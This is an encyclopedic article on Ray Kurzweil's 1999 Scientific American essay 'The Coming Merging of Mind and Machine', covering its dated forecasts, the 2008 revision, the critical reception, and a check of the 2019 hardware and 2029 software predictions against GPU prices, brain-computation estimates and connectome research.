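# Kurzweil's 1999 Scientific American essay "The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine"

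## The essay and its dated forecasts

"The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine" is a short essay by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Scientific American published it in a fall 1999 special issue, "Your Bionic Future". Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of a human brain by 2019, that the software of intelligence would follow by 2029, and that people would merge with their machines before the end of the 21st century.

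Kurzweil was 51 when the essay appeared and was known for his inventions. He had led the teams that built a print-to-speech reading machine for blind people, the first software to recognise printed letters in any typeface, a commercial speech recogniser with a large vocabulary, and a music synthesizer that could convincingly imitate a grand piano. Forecasting was his second career. His first book of predictions came out in 1990, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* followed in January 1999, with separate chapters on life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The essay condenses that book, keeping its central argument and a few dates but omitting the long list of forecasts for 2009 that critics later focused on most. Its earliest dated forecast is for 2019.

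The essay exists in two versions. Kurzweil (2003) reprinted the 1999 text in *The Ray Kurzweil Reader*, a free collection of 30 essays. His notice for the collection dates the essays from 2001 to 2003, apparently the years they were posted on his website. The 2008 text, revised for a special report on robots, is the one on the magazine's website, as Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). The editor's note there gives only the 2008 printing as the origin, so someone who finds the essay that way could easily mistake a twenty-year forecast for a twelve-year one.

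### The argument

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next. He counts technology as a continuation of the biological evolution that produced humans. His evidence is a series of shrinking intervals. Multicellular life appeared about 700 million years ago, mammals took over about 65 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* arrived perhaps 500,000 years ago. Early humans needed tens of thousands of years to discover that a stone sharpened on both sides made a useful tool. Major changes in technology later came centuries apart, and now come a few years apart. He equates the technological progress of the 19th century with that of the ten centuries before it. Kurzweil offers no unit for progress, so the pattern depends a good deal on which events he picks.

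Kurzweil measured progress in computing by plotting 49 well-known calculating machines of the 20th century by price-performance, meaning the number of instructions per second that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year after that. Because the doubling time itself shrank, growth was faster than exponential. Kurzweil (1999) called it "double-exponential" in *The Web Within Us*, a companion essay for the magazine Business 2.0. Price-performance grows about 10,000-fold in 40 years at the earliest rate and about a million-fold in 20 years at the latest rate.

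Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is only one part of this history. Kurzweil expected it to end around 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. He named circuits with thousands of layers, carbon nanotubes, optical computing and molecular computing as technologies that would then take over. His forecast past 2019 therefore depends on the Law of Accelerating Returns, not on any property of silicon.

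Kurzweil knew the obvious objection, that trends change when conditions change. He answers in the essay that an evolutionary process draws on two things, its own growing order and the chaos of its surroundings, and that both are "essentially without limit". That answer is about evolution in general and gives no reason why a particular replacement for the silicon chip should arrive on time or at a price that keeps the trend going.

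Kurzweil granted that processing power is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. A machine also needs methods that turn raw computing into human-level ability, which he called the software of intelligence. Programmers can write rules by hand or let a system learn through neural networks (simplified mathematical models of brain cells) or genetic algorithms, which breed solutions through simulated evolution. But he expected the decisive help to come from reverse-engineering the brain: scanning it, working out how it processes information, and copying its methods. Scanning could mean slicing a frozen brain very thinly or using better versions of the imaging machines then in use. Eventually, nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the capillaries, could record the brain from inside. He answered those who thought the task hopeless by pointing to the Human Genome Project,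 which had also looked impractical at the start.

The same tools can connect the brain to machines. When Kurzweil wrote, surgeons were already placing electrodes in patients' brains to control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, cochlear implants were restoring hearing, and a team at Emory University had given a paralysed stroke patient an implant that let him move a cursor. An electronic device that detects a neuron firing can also trigger or suppress the firing, so a nanobot that maps the brain might later feed it artificial experiences or add to its memory.

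Kurzweil argues that machines also have the advantage of sharing knowledge easily. A computer can copy what it has learned to billions of others at once, while a person who has learned French cannot transfer that knowledge to a friend. He therefore expects machines to surpass human level quickly after reaching it. He thinks the two kinds of mind will by then be hard to tell apart, and asks what would still separate a human brain that implants have enhanced a millionfold from a machine that began as a copy of a human brain. He concedes that no objective test can settle whether such a machine is conscious, but predicts that people will believe it when it says it is.

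Some of these steps could happen without the others. Cheap computing could arrive on schedule without the software, and an implant that sharpens memory does not require human-level artificial intelligence. The last step, the merger, depends on nearly all the others.

### The dated claims

The 1999 text attaches a date, or at least a rough period, to each of the following.

| Date in the 1999 text | Forecast |
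|---|---|
| Early in the 21st century | The intelligence of machines exceeds that of humans |
| Within several decades | Machines show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills |
| Several decades away | Nanobots sophisticated enough to explore the brain from its capillaries |
| 2019 | $1,000 buys a brain-equivalent, 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second |
| 2019 | Moore's Law has run its course, and new kinds of computer continue the growth |
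| 2020s | Neural implants improve the senses, memory and thinking |
| Third decade of the century | Complete maps of the brain's computationally relevant features, and copies of its designs in advanced computers |
| 2029 | The software of intelligence is "largely mastered" |
| 2029 | An average personal computer equals 1,000 brains |
| 2030 | Virtual meetings with other people are compellingly real |
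| 2055 | $1,000 of computing equals all human brains on Earth |
| Before 2100 | Humans merge with their technology |

The hardware forecasts all depend on the same starting point and doubling time. If a $1,000 machine equals one brain in 2019 and price-performance doubles every year, ten doublings give 1,024 brains in 2029. Another 26 would give about 69 billion by 2055, several times the projected world population, so the last forecast has some margin. An error in the starting point or the doubling time would move all three dates.

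Kurzweil expects brain maps in the third decade of the century and, by 2029, the mastery of software that the maps are meant to make possible. That leaves only a few years to turn a map into an understanding, and none if the maps come late in the decade. Kurzweil's defence is that regions of the brain are highly redundant, so engineers can learn each region's methods without tracing every connection, and can begin before the maps are complete.

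In the essay, Kurzweil predicted that software would be "largely mastered" by 2029 and that machines would have the full range of human abilities "within several decades", which could mean 2040 or later. People often summarize this as a prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote. He went further in the book, predicting that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI could pass as human by that year. John Rennie describes the bet in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

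### What changed between 1999 and 2008

Nine years later Kurzweil changed very few of his dates. He moved the forecast of a $1,000 brain-equivalent from "by 2019" to "around 2020". This looks like a small retreat, and it brought the essay back into line with the book. There he had written "around the year 2020" and, in the chapter on 2019, had put the price of a brain's worth of computing at $4,000. He left the forecasts for 2029, 2030 and 2055 unchanged.

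The forecast for machines with the full range of human abilities changed from "several decades" to "a quarter of a century", which made it specific enough to check. Counted from 2008, the deadline is 2033, four years after the software is supposed to be largely available. Nanobots went from several decades away to "a couple of decades away at least". Since nine years had passed, their expected arrival hardly moved, and "at least" left it open. Kurzweil was bolder in Business 2.0, where he wrote in December 1999 that nanobot technology would be feasible by 2030 and that brain scanning would be a prominent use of it.

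Two deletions in the 2008 text affect the reasoning. In 1999 Kurzweil calculated the brain's processing power from the number of its neurons and their connections. In 2008 he gave exactly the same figure but based it on simulations of particular brain regions. He also removed his praise of Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down as rules. The 2008 text still lists hand-written rules as one route to intelligent software but gives no example, and its emphasis is more clearly on systems that learn and on copying the brain.

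The 2008 version mentions Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and says that the genome project finished on time in 2003, so both passages must have been added after 1999. Other passages found only in the 2008 version may date from 1999, because the 2003 reprint may be shorter than the original magazine text.

### Reception

Press attention in 1999 and 2000 went to the book. No published response to the essay itself has turned up, so its early reception has to be inferred from the book's.

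Much of that reception was warm. In the Boston Globe, the physicist Chet Raymo credited Kurzweil with a better record than most at foreseeing the digital future. Jim Bencivenga, who interviewed him for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999), urged readers to take the predictions very seriously. Kurzweil told him that the century's technologies would meet humanity's material needs, and that a budding musician would be making a big mistake to study computer science instead. By January 2000, in MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000), he was joking that the media frenzy around him came only "every thousand years".

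Philosophers were less enthusiastic. Colin McGinn, in The New York Times, praised the writing and allowed that machines might one day behave like people, but doubted that anyone could know whether they had an inner life. John Searle, in The New York Review of Books, denied that computation alone could produce one. Diane Proudfoot complained in Science of inaccurate history and flawed philosophy, which gave her "little confidence in his imaginings about the future". McGinn's and Searle's objections concern consciousness and do not affect the forecast of when $1,000 will buy a given amount of computing. A machine could also fulfill most of the predictions in the table above without having any experiences.

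Kurzweil's forecasts frightened Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in April 2000. Joy traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a 1998 conference, when Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of his forthcoming book. Joy accepted the hardware trend. He thought that by 2030 industry could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for what Kurzweil had in mind. He feared that, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism, nanobot or robot might copy itself, and that a small group might build one using knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He proposed "relinquishment", a deliberate decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge.

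Kurzweil had seen the danger too. In the Business 2.0 essay, he warned that governments or extremists could put spying nanobots in the water supply, and he suggested patrol nanobots, modelled on antivirus software, to hunt them down. The two men thus disagreed about whether defence could keep up with attack, though their timetables were fairly close.

Scientific American grew more sceptical. In September 2003 its editors opened a special issue, "Better Brains", with Kurzweil's vision and then set it aside. They wrote that the aim of brain research was to correct defects and improve on the normal, "not for us all to become cousins of the Terminator or Max Headroom". In *Planning A Head*, a letter that the magazine printed in January 2004, Kurzweil (2003) attributed the disagreement to time frames. He wrote that a generation of technology lasted five to eight years and that scientists rarely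 looked past the next one. At a constant pace, thirty years would hold about four to six generations, but Kurzweil counted on a dozen because he held that the pace doubles every decade. His forecasts therefore depend heavily on the Law of Accelerating Returns. Without the doubling, neuroscience would advance less than half as far between 2003 and the 2030s as he supposed.

The science writer John Horgan was blunter in *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 Scientific American post on the "Singularity", Kurzweil's later name for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life. In the subtitle, Horgan told readers not to believe in the Singularity, even though technology moguls and The New York Times might. In December 2010 the magazine's website published a chapter by Carl Zimmer, who had heard Kurzweil speak in New York and then visited researchers working on brain implants and related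 technology. None of them took Kurzweil's vision of the future seriously, though Zimmer found even their cautious expectations unsettling.

Zimmer's main objection was to the step from scanning to software. He argued that scientific understanding does not advance at the same pace as technological power, and his example was the genome, Kurzweil's favourite precedent. Sequencing became fast and cheap, as the exponential curve implied. But biologists found about 20,000 protein-coding genes where they had expected about 100,000, did not know what many of them do, and had few of the cures that some people had promised. If brains resemble genomes in this respect, scientists could complete a map of the brain on schedule without having discovered the software of intelligence.

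Rennie, who was editor in chief of Scientific American from 1994 to 2009, when both versions of the essay appeared, criticized Kurzweil's predictions in an IEEE Spectrum article, also from December 2010. He respected Kurzweil as an inventor and thought him good on near-term trends, but complained that most of the predictions had "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". His example was Kurzweil's statement at a 2005 conference that computers would disappear by 2010. The statement was false if taken literally, but if it meant that computing would spread into phones and other small devices, it had already come true by 2005, since the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones dated from 2002. Kurzweil, who by his own count had got 89 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 entirely right, objected to "myopic interpretations" of his words. Two months later, in *The immortal ambitions of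 Ray Kurzweil*, a Scientific American review of a documentary about Kurzweil, Rennie (2011) faulted the film for leaving his claims unquestioned.

Rennie was writing about the books and talks, but his complaint fits parts of the essay. People could disagree, even afterward, about what counts as "largely mastered" or "compellingly real", or which features of the brain are "computationally relevant" and belong on a map. The forecast for 2019 is much less open to dispute because Kurzweil specified a year, a price and a number of calculations per second.

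## The 2019 forecast: a brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying three round numbers: 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and an assumed 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10^16, his figure of 20 million billion calculations per second. The 200 reflects how quickly a connection recovers after a signal. In a later talk, Kurzweil (2007) put this recovery time at five to ten milliseconds and conceded that these events are "not exactly calculations" but analogue transactions under digital control.

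In the book, Kurzweil started his estimate of computing power from 1997, when $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do about 2 billion connection calculations per second, and assumed that this would double every year. Twenty-three doublings multiply it by about 8.4 million, which gives 1.7 × 10^16 for $2,000 in 2020. On the same curve, a brain-equivalent costs $4,000 in 2019, the price given in the book's chapter on that year, and does not fall to $1,000 until 2021. The essay's forecast of $1,000 in 2019 is therefore two doublings more optimistic than the calculation behind it. The forecasts for 2029 and 2055 have the same error.

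Another figure in the essay implies a later date, 2024. Kurzweil wrote that a $1,000 computer was gaining one MIPS (a million instructions per second) every day. If speed doubles yearly, a machine gaining 365 MIPS a year must be running at about 365/ln 2, or 527 MIPS. Reaching 20 billion MIPS from there takes about 25 doublings, or 25 years. Some of the difference comes from the units. An instruction is one step of a general-purpose processor, while a connection calculation is a multiplication and an addition, and a specialised chip can do many of those at once. Kurzweil does not seem to have revisited the figure, which is still one MIPS a day in the 2008 Scientific American text. At yearly doubling, it should have reached 512 MIPS a day by then.

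### What the money bought

Kurzweil specified constant dollars. A thousand dollars in 1999 was worth about $1,530 in 2019 and is worth roughly $2,000 in late 2026. In 2019, $1,530 bought a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that NVIDIA had launched at $999 to $1,199, and a modest computer to put it in. Graphics cards are the right comparison because they do many simple calculations in parallel, as Kurzweil's neural-network chips did. In late 2026, $2,000 buys a GeForce RTX 5080 but no computer to put it in. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported that price at the end of October for the card, which has a list price of $999.

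A card's speed depends on its numerical precision, or how many bits it uses for each number. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. The figures for the older card come from Tübingen ML Cloud's *Rtx 2080 ti*, and those for the newer one come from NVIDIA. The shortfall is 2 × 10^16 operations per second divided by the card's speed.

| Precision | RTX 2080 Ti (2019) | Shortfall | RTX 5080 (2026) | Shortfall |
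|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 14.2 | 1,400 | 56.3 | 355 |
| 16-bit | 113.8 | 176 | 225.1 | 89 |
| 8-bit | 227.7 | 88 | 450.2 | 44 |
| 4-bit | 455.4 | 44 | 900.4 | 22 |

At 16 bits, which is precise enough for much neural-network work, the forecast missed by a factor of about 180 in 2019. The most favorable row still leaves a factor of 44. These figures use peak rates, which real programs seldom reach. Manufacturers also count a multiplication and its addition as two operations, so every shortfall doubles if one connection calculation includes both. The forecast still fails at the book's price of $4,000, or about $6,100 in 2019 dollars. That would buy five of the older cards, which together would be 35 times too slow at 16 bits.

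Growth up to 2019 was faster than the size of the miss suggests. Twenty yearly doublings from 527 MIPS give about 550 trillion instructions per second, and the RTX 2080 Ti reaches 455 trillion 4-bit operations per second. This comparison is lenient because it counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a full instruction. Still, it suggests that Kurzweil's starting point was a large part of the problem, and that graphics chips and low precision made up for much of the slower progress elsewhere. Growth slowed sharply after 2019. For about the same inflation-adjusted price, a buyer in 2026 gets twice the speed at 4, 8 or 16 bits, while seven yearly doublings would have given 128 times the speed.

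Researchers who have measured price-performance mostly find doubling times well over a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and puts the doubling time at 2.46 years, or 2.07 years for the models common in machine-learning research. It also lists earlier estimates, including one of 1.6 years that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. After twenty years, doubling every year yields about 180 times as much computing per dollar as doubling every 1.6 years.

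The answer again depends on precision. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used the prices at which shops and resellers sold cards. A tenfold improvement took about 17 years for 32-bit calculations, 10 years for 16-bit ones, and 5 years for 16-bit multiply-and-add operations, the kind that neural networks need most. Those rates mean doubling times of about 5, 3 and 1.5 years. AI Impacts suspected that the fastest trend was partly a "catching up" effect, as designers gave more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic. Designers can lower precision only a few more times, because each step halves the number of bits to roughly double the speed, and from 4 bits only two halvings remain.

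The specialised chips in AI data centres have improved faster. Epoch AI found that their performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, though nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives doubling times for performance, ignoring price, of 1.44 years at 16 bits and 1.69 years at 32 bits. But these chips are no better value than a graphics card. At Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025, $2,000 buys about 350 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than an RTX 5080 delivers.

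Ordinary buyers then got less computing for their money in 2026, as graphics card prices rose. In August, Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blamed the rising cost of video memory. By the autumn, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that card prices had risen 35% in three months. At list price, $2,000 would have bought two RTX 5080s, so the increase has undone about one doubling of computing per dollar. The increase may be temporary. AI Impacts attributed a similar rise in 2017 to demand from cryptocurrency miners.

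A $1,000 computer equal to 1,000 brains by 2029 is out of reach. It would need 2 × 10^19 calculations per second, about 22,000 times the RTX 5080's speed at 4 bits. Three years of progress at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI would bring a little more than a threefold gain. If the doubling time stays between 1.7 and 2.46 years, $1,000 in 1999 money will buy the equivalent of one brain between 2034 and 2043, depending on the precision of the calculations.

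### How much computing is a brain?

These shortfalls all depend on Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, and other estimates differ from it by large factors. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work without imitating each connection, and his figure was 200 times smaller. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

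Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed he equated with 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison is weak support because he had no independent way to measure that fraction. Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume. Moravec acknowledged that his figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one. He said it applies to very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of thousands of neurons do together.

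The 2019 forecast came true by Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second. The RTX 2080 Ti does slightly more, at 114 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Moravec's own forecast, that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s, also looks right by this measure.

Kurzweil changed his estimate of the computing needed to match a brain. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he put it at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. In 2007 he maintained that 10^14 would be enough to reproduce the function of every region of the brain, and expected $1,000 to buy that by about 2018 or 2019, which is the forecast that came true. The 2008 text went back to 2 × 10^16. Cutting the target by a factor of 200 should have brought the date forward by nearly eight years if computing power per dollar doubled every year, but the date hardly changed.

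The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the available methods of estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. His estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ranged from about 10^13 to 10^17. If 10^15 is right, a $1,000 machine was about nine times too slow at 16-bit precision in 2019 and is still about four times too slow.

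The range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers a little over 13 doublings. If price-performance doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, an error as large as the whole range shifts the date by about 13 years, which is tolerable in a forecast of this kind. If it doubles every 2.46 years, the same error shifts the date by about 33 years.

Calculations per second also don't measure memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100,000 gigabytes. An RTX 5080 passes his test for speed but has only 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than he allowed. Its memory is also too slow for Kurzweil's method. Reading one byte for each of 100 trillion connections 200 times a second means moving 20 quadrillion bytes per second, and the card moves 960 billion, about 20,000 times less.

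### Moore's Law and its successors

Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by about 2019. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) was firmer, writing "no later than the year 2019". Transistors kept shrinking after that. The RTX 2080 Ti of 2018 has about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, and the RTX 4080 of 2022 has about 121 million. That is nearly a fivefold increase in four years, more than the fourfold increase that doubling every two years would have produced. Density in this class of card then stopped rising. The RTX 5080 of 2025 has almost exactly the same density as the RTX 4080 and slightly fewer transistors in total. NVIDIA used a 4-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for both, so its choice of process explains the lack of progress at least as well as physical limits do. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture* now refers to "the End of Moore's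 Law", but it presents AI-generated graphics as the solution, so NVIDIA had a reason to stress the problem.

Kurzweil was roughly right that shrinking transistors would stop being enough, but mostly wrong about what would replace it. Of the replacements he predicted, stacked circuits have come closest to happening. NVIDIA (2025) described a data-centre chip that joins two large pieces of silicon and surrounds them with eight stacks of memory. Each stack is about a dozen layers high, whereas Kurzweil wrote of thousands of layers of circuits. The chip performs 15 million billion 4-bit operations per second, nominally three-quarters of a brain-equivalent, but costs tens of thousands of dollars.

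The other candidates are still mostly experimental. Kurzweil claimed that a one-inch cube of carbon nanotube circuits would be at least a million times more powerful than the human brain. In 2019, when such circuits were supposed to be taking over, engineers at MIT built a working microprocessor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, while the RTX 2080 Ti had 18.6 billion silicon ones. Optical links carry data between machines in data centres, but consumer computers don't calculate with light or molecules. In 2007 Kurzweil had said that few knowledgeable people still doubted three-dimensional molecular computing. He added that even without it, flat silicon chips would reach the lower target he set that year on time, which proved the better forecast.

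Much of the growth since 1999 came instead from specialised hardware, such as graphics processors that run thousands of calculations at once and circuits that do only the multiply-and-add operations of neural networks. Kurzweil's measure counts these gains. He preferred speed per dollar to transistor counts because it reflects every kind of improvement in computer design, including parallel processing.

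### The dispute over extrapolation

In their 2011 MIT Technology Review article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the reasoning behind the curves. They argued that the Law of Accelerating Returns describes past rates of progress and, unlike a law of physics, could stop holding. They also argued that continued growth in hardware depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet and that may not come on time.

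Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with an analogy from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the temperature and pressure of the whole gas are predictable. Similarly, he argued, individual projects and inventions are unpredictable, but the overall price-performance of computing follows a smooth curve. The analogy is limited because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of vast numbers of molecules, whereas Kurzweil's curve rests on a few technologies and a century of data.

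The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then levels off as it nears a limit. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but argues that when one approach reaches its limit, another takes over, so a series of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. He counts five such approaches in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Modis thought the whole series would itself form a larger S-curve.

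Kurzweil's forecast has some historical support. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest chip features were about 3 micrometres wide, engineers gave detailed reasons why chips were near their limits, and that manufacturers then solved the problems and sped up. But five computing approaches provide only four transitions from one to the next, and even a sixth that was certain to arrive could improve at a different rate. Measurements since 2006 show that computing has kept getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, so it has not levelled off as an S-curve eventually must. But the amount of computing a dollar buys has not kept doubling every year, let alone grown faster than that, and the 2019 date depended on yearly doubling.

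### Grading the whole list

Several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions in bulk, but none of them graded the essay. They used longer lists, mostly from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which cover subjects from portable computers to education and warfare.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" predictions were those he thought would come true within a year or two. He counted both of the top grades as successes, which gives a success rate of 86%. Earlier the same year he had counted 108 predictions in the same material, so the total depends on how someone divides up the text.

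For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked outside volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people responded, one of whom rated every statement. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a website called Youtopia, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong still thought this a respectable result for ten-year predictions, because most of them were far from yes-or-no guesses, but he considered Kurzweil very poor at assessing himself.

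In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. 34 volunteers returned 3,078 ratings, more than half of them outright "false". The longer horizon most likely explains the drop in accuracy, since the source and method were nearly the same. An error in an assumed growth rate compounds over twenty years, and many of the 2019 forecasts needed several technologies to be ready at the same time.

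The software engineer Dan Luu gave by far the lowest score, 7%, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). People who cited the 86% figure had pointed to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded that list as it stood when one of them cited it. The list draws on several books and includes much more than the forecasts for 2009, so his score and Kurzweil's are for different sets of predictions. Luu also worked alone and was much stricter with vague wording than Kurzweil had been.

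The gap between 86% and 42% is more informative, because both Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers were judging the same chapter about the same year. Kurzweil knew what he had meant by each sentence and gave credit for near misses, while the volunteers had only the text and often had to decide whether a technology that existed in 2009 was as common as he had predicted. Luu traced most of the failures to the single habit of assuming exponential growth in almost every field, including many where growth turned out much slower.

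## The 2029 forecast: the software of intelligence

Kurzweil expected cheap hardware first and the software of intelligence ten years later. The software has advanced a long way even though $1,000 still doesn't buy a brain-equivalent of computing, because the companies that build AI spend billions of dollars on hardware. A company with 100,000 of the data-centre chips that NVIDIA described in 2025 nominally has about 75,000 brain-equivalents. The missed price forecast affects who can own a brain-equivalent machine much more than whether anyone can write its software.

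### Three routes to the software

The most laborious route was to write out the rules of intelligence by hand, and Kurzweil's example was Cyc. Lenat's team entered common knowledge that people rarely write down, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they die. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. When he died in 2023, it held tens of millions of rules and facts and had some specialised commercial uses, but it still could not learn the rest that way.

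Kurzweil also described neural networks and genetic algorithms, self-organizing methods that find patterns without a programmer spelling them out. A neural network does this by adjusting the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons.

Kurzweil expected most from reverse-engineering the brain, which he joked was "not even copyrighted". In the 2008 text on Scientific American's website, his example of early success was speech recognition, where engineers had copied the brain's first stages of sound processing. He continued to emphasize reverse-engineering for years. *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) gave 2029 as his date for a functioning artificial brain.

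Developers built today's AI systems by training neural networks, without copying a brain. They take a network with billions of adjustable numbers and have it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text, across much of what people have written. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how each number contributed to the error and adjusts that number slightly. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

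Neuroscience did contribute ideas. The artificial neuron began in 1943 as a simplified model of a real neuron, and the layered design of early image-recognition networks came from studies of the visual cortex in cats. But Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and they chose it partly because it trains efficiently on parallel chips. In speech recognition, the part borrowed from neuroscience can be small. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) receives sound on a frequency scale based on human hearing, but it learned nearly everything else from 680,000 hours of recordings.

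Genetic algorithms have had a smaller role. In 2025 Google DeepMind combined one with language models in AlphaEvolve. The models propose changes to a program, and an evolutionary search keeps the best versions. One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting in the book that by 2019 most computing would go to neural networks and genetic algorithms. Many AI researchers had little faith in either at the time. But he was wrong to think that such systems would need designs taken from the brain to reach human level. He had tied his software forecast to his forecast for brain mapping, but late brain maps need not delay the software.

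He was also largely right about copying. A trained model is a file, and any suitable computer that loads it has all of the model's abilities. But Kurzweil wrote that machines would "share immediately what they learn", and current models mostly don't. What a model learns in one conversation stays in that conversation or in one user's stored notes, unless the developer uses it to train a new version. Models with different designs also can't share abilities by exchanging files, although one can be trained to imitate the other's answers.

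Kurzweil got the order of events wrong. Machines came close to human level by learning from human writing, whereas he expected them to reach human level first and then master all human knowledge.

### Scanning the brain

Kurzweil wanted the slices of a frozen brain to show every neuron, every connection and the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. He mentioned a condemned murderer who had let the US National Library of Medicine scan his body. The scan took up 15 billion bytes, but Kurzweil acknowledged that its resolution was far too low to show this much detail.

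Neuroscientists now make connectomes in much this way, although they preserve the tissue with chemicals and set it in resin. A machine cuts slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, an electron microscope photographs them, and software traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents the connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024) maps about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos,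 so the map can be compared with that activity.

| Brain or sample | Published | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | about 50 million |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2024 | about 57,000, including supporting cells | about 150 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 mm³ | 2025 | more than 200,000, including supporting cells | about 520 million |
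| Whole human brain | not mapped | about 86 billion neurons | about 100 trillion |

The images of the human sample took up 1.4 petabytes, more than 90,000 times as much data as the scan of the murderer's entire body. A whole human brain, with a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would need about 1.7 billion terabytes at the same resolution. Correction is another bottleneck. The fruit fly connectome took about 33 person-years of checking. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million person-years, and human neurons are far larger and more branched than a fly's. Better software would reduce the checking time, but the reduction would have to be enormous.

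Complete maps are therefore not achievable by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030. The largest mapped volume of mammalian brain was one cubic millimetre in 2024. If it doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil assumed for computing, it would reach 64 cubic millimetres in 2030, about an eighth of a mouse brain, and the volume of a whole human brain in about 2044.

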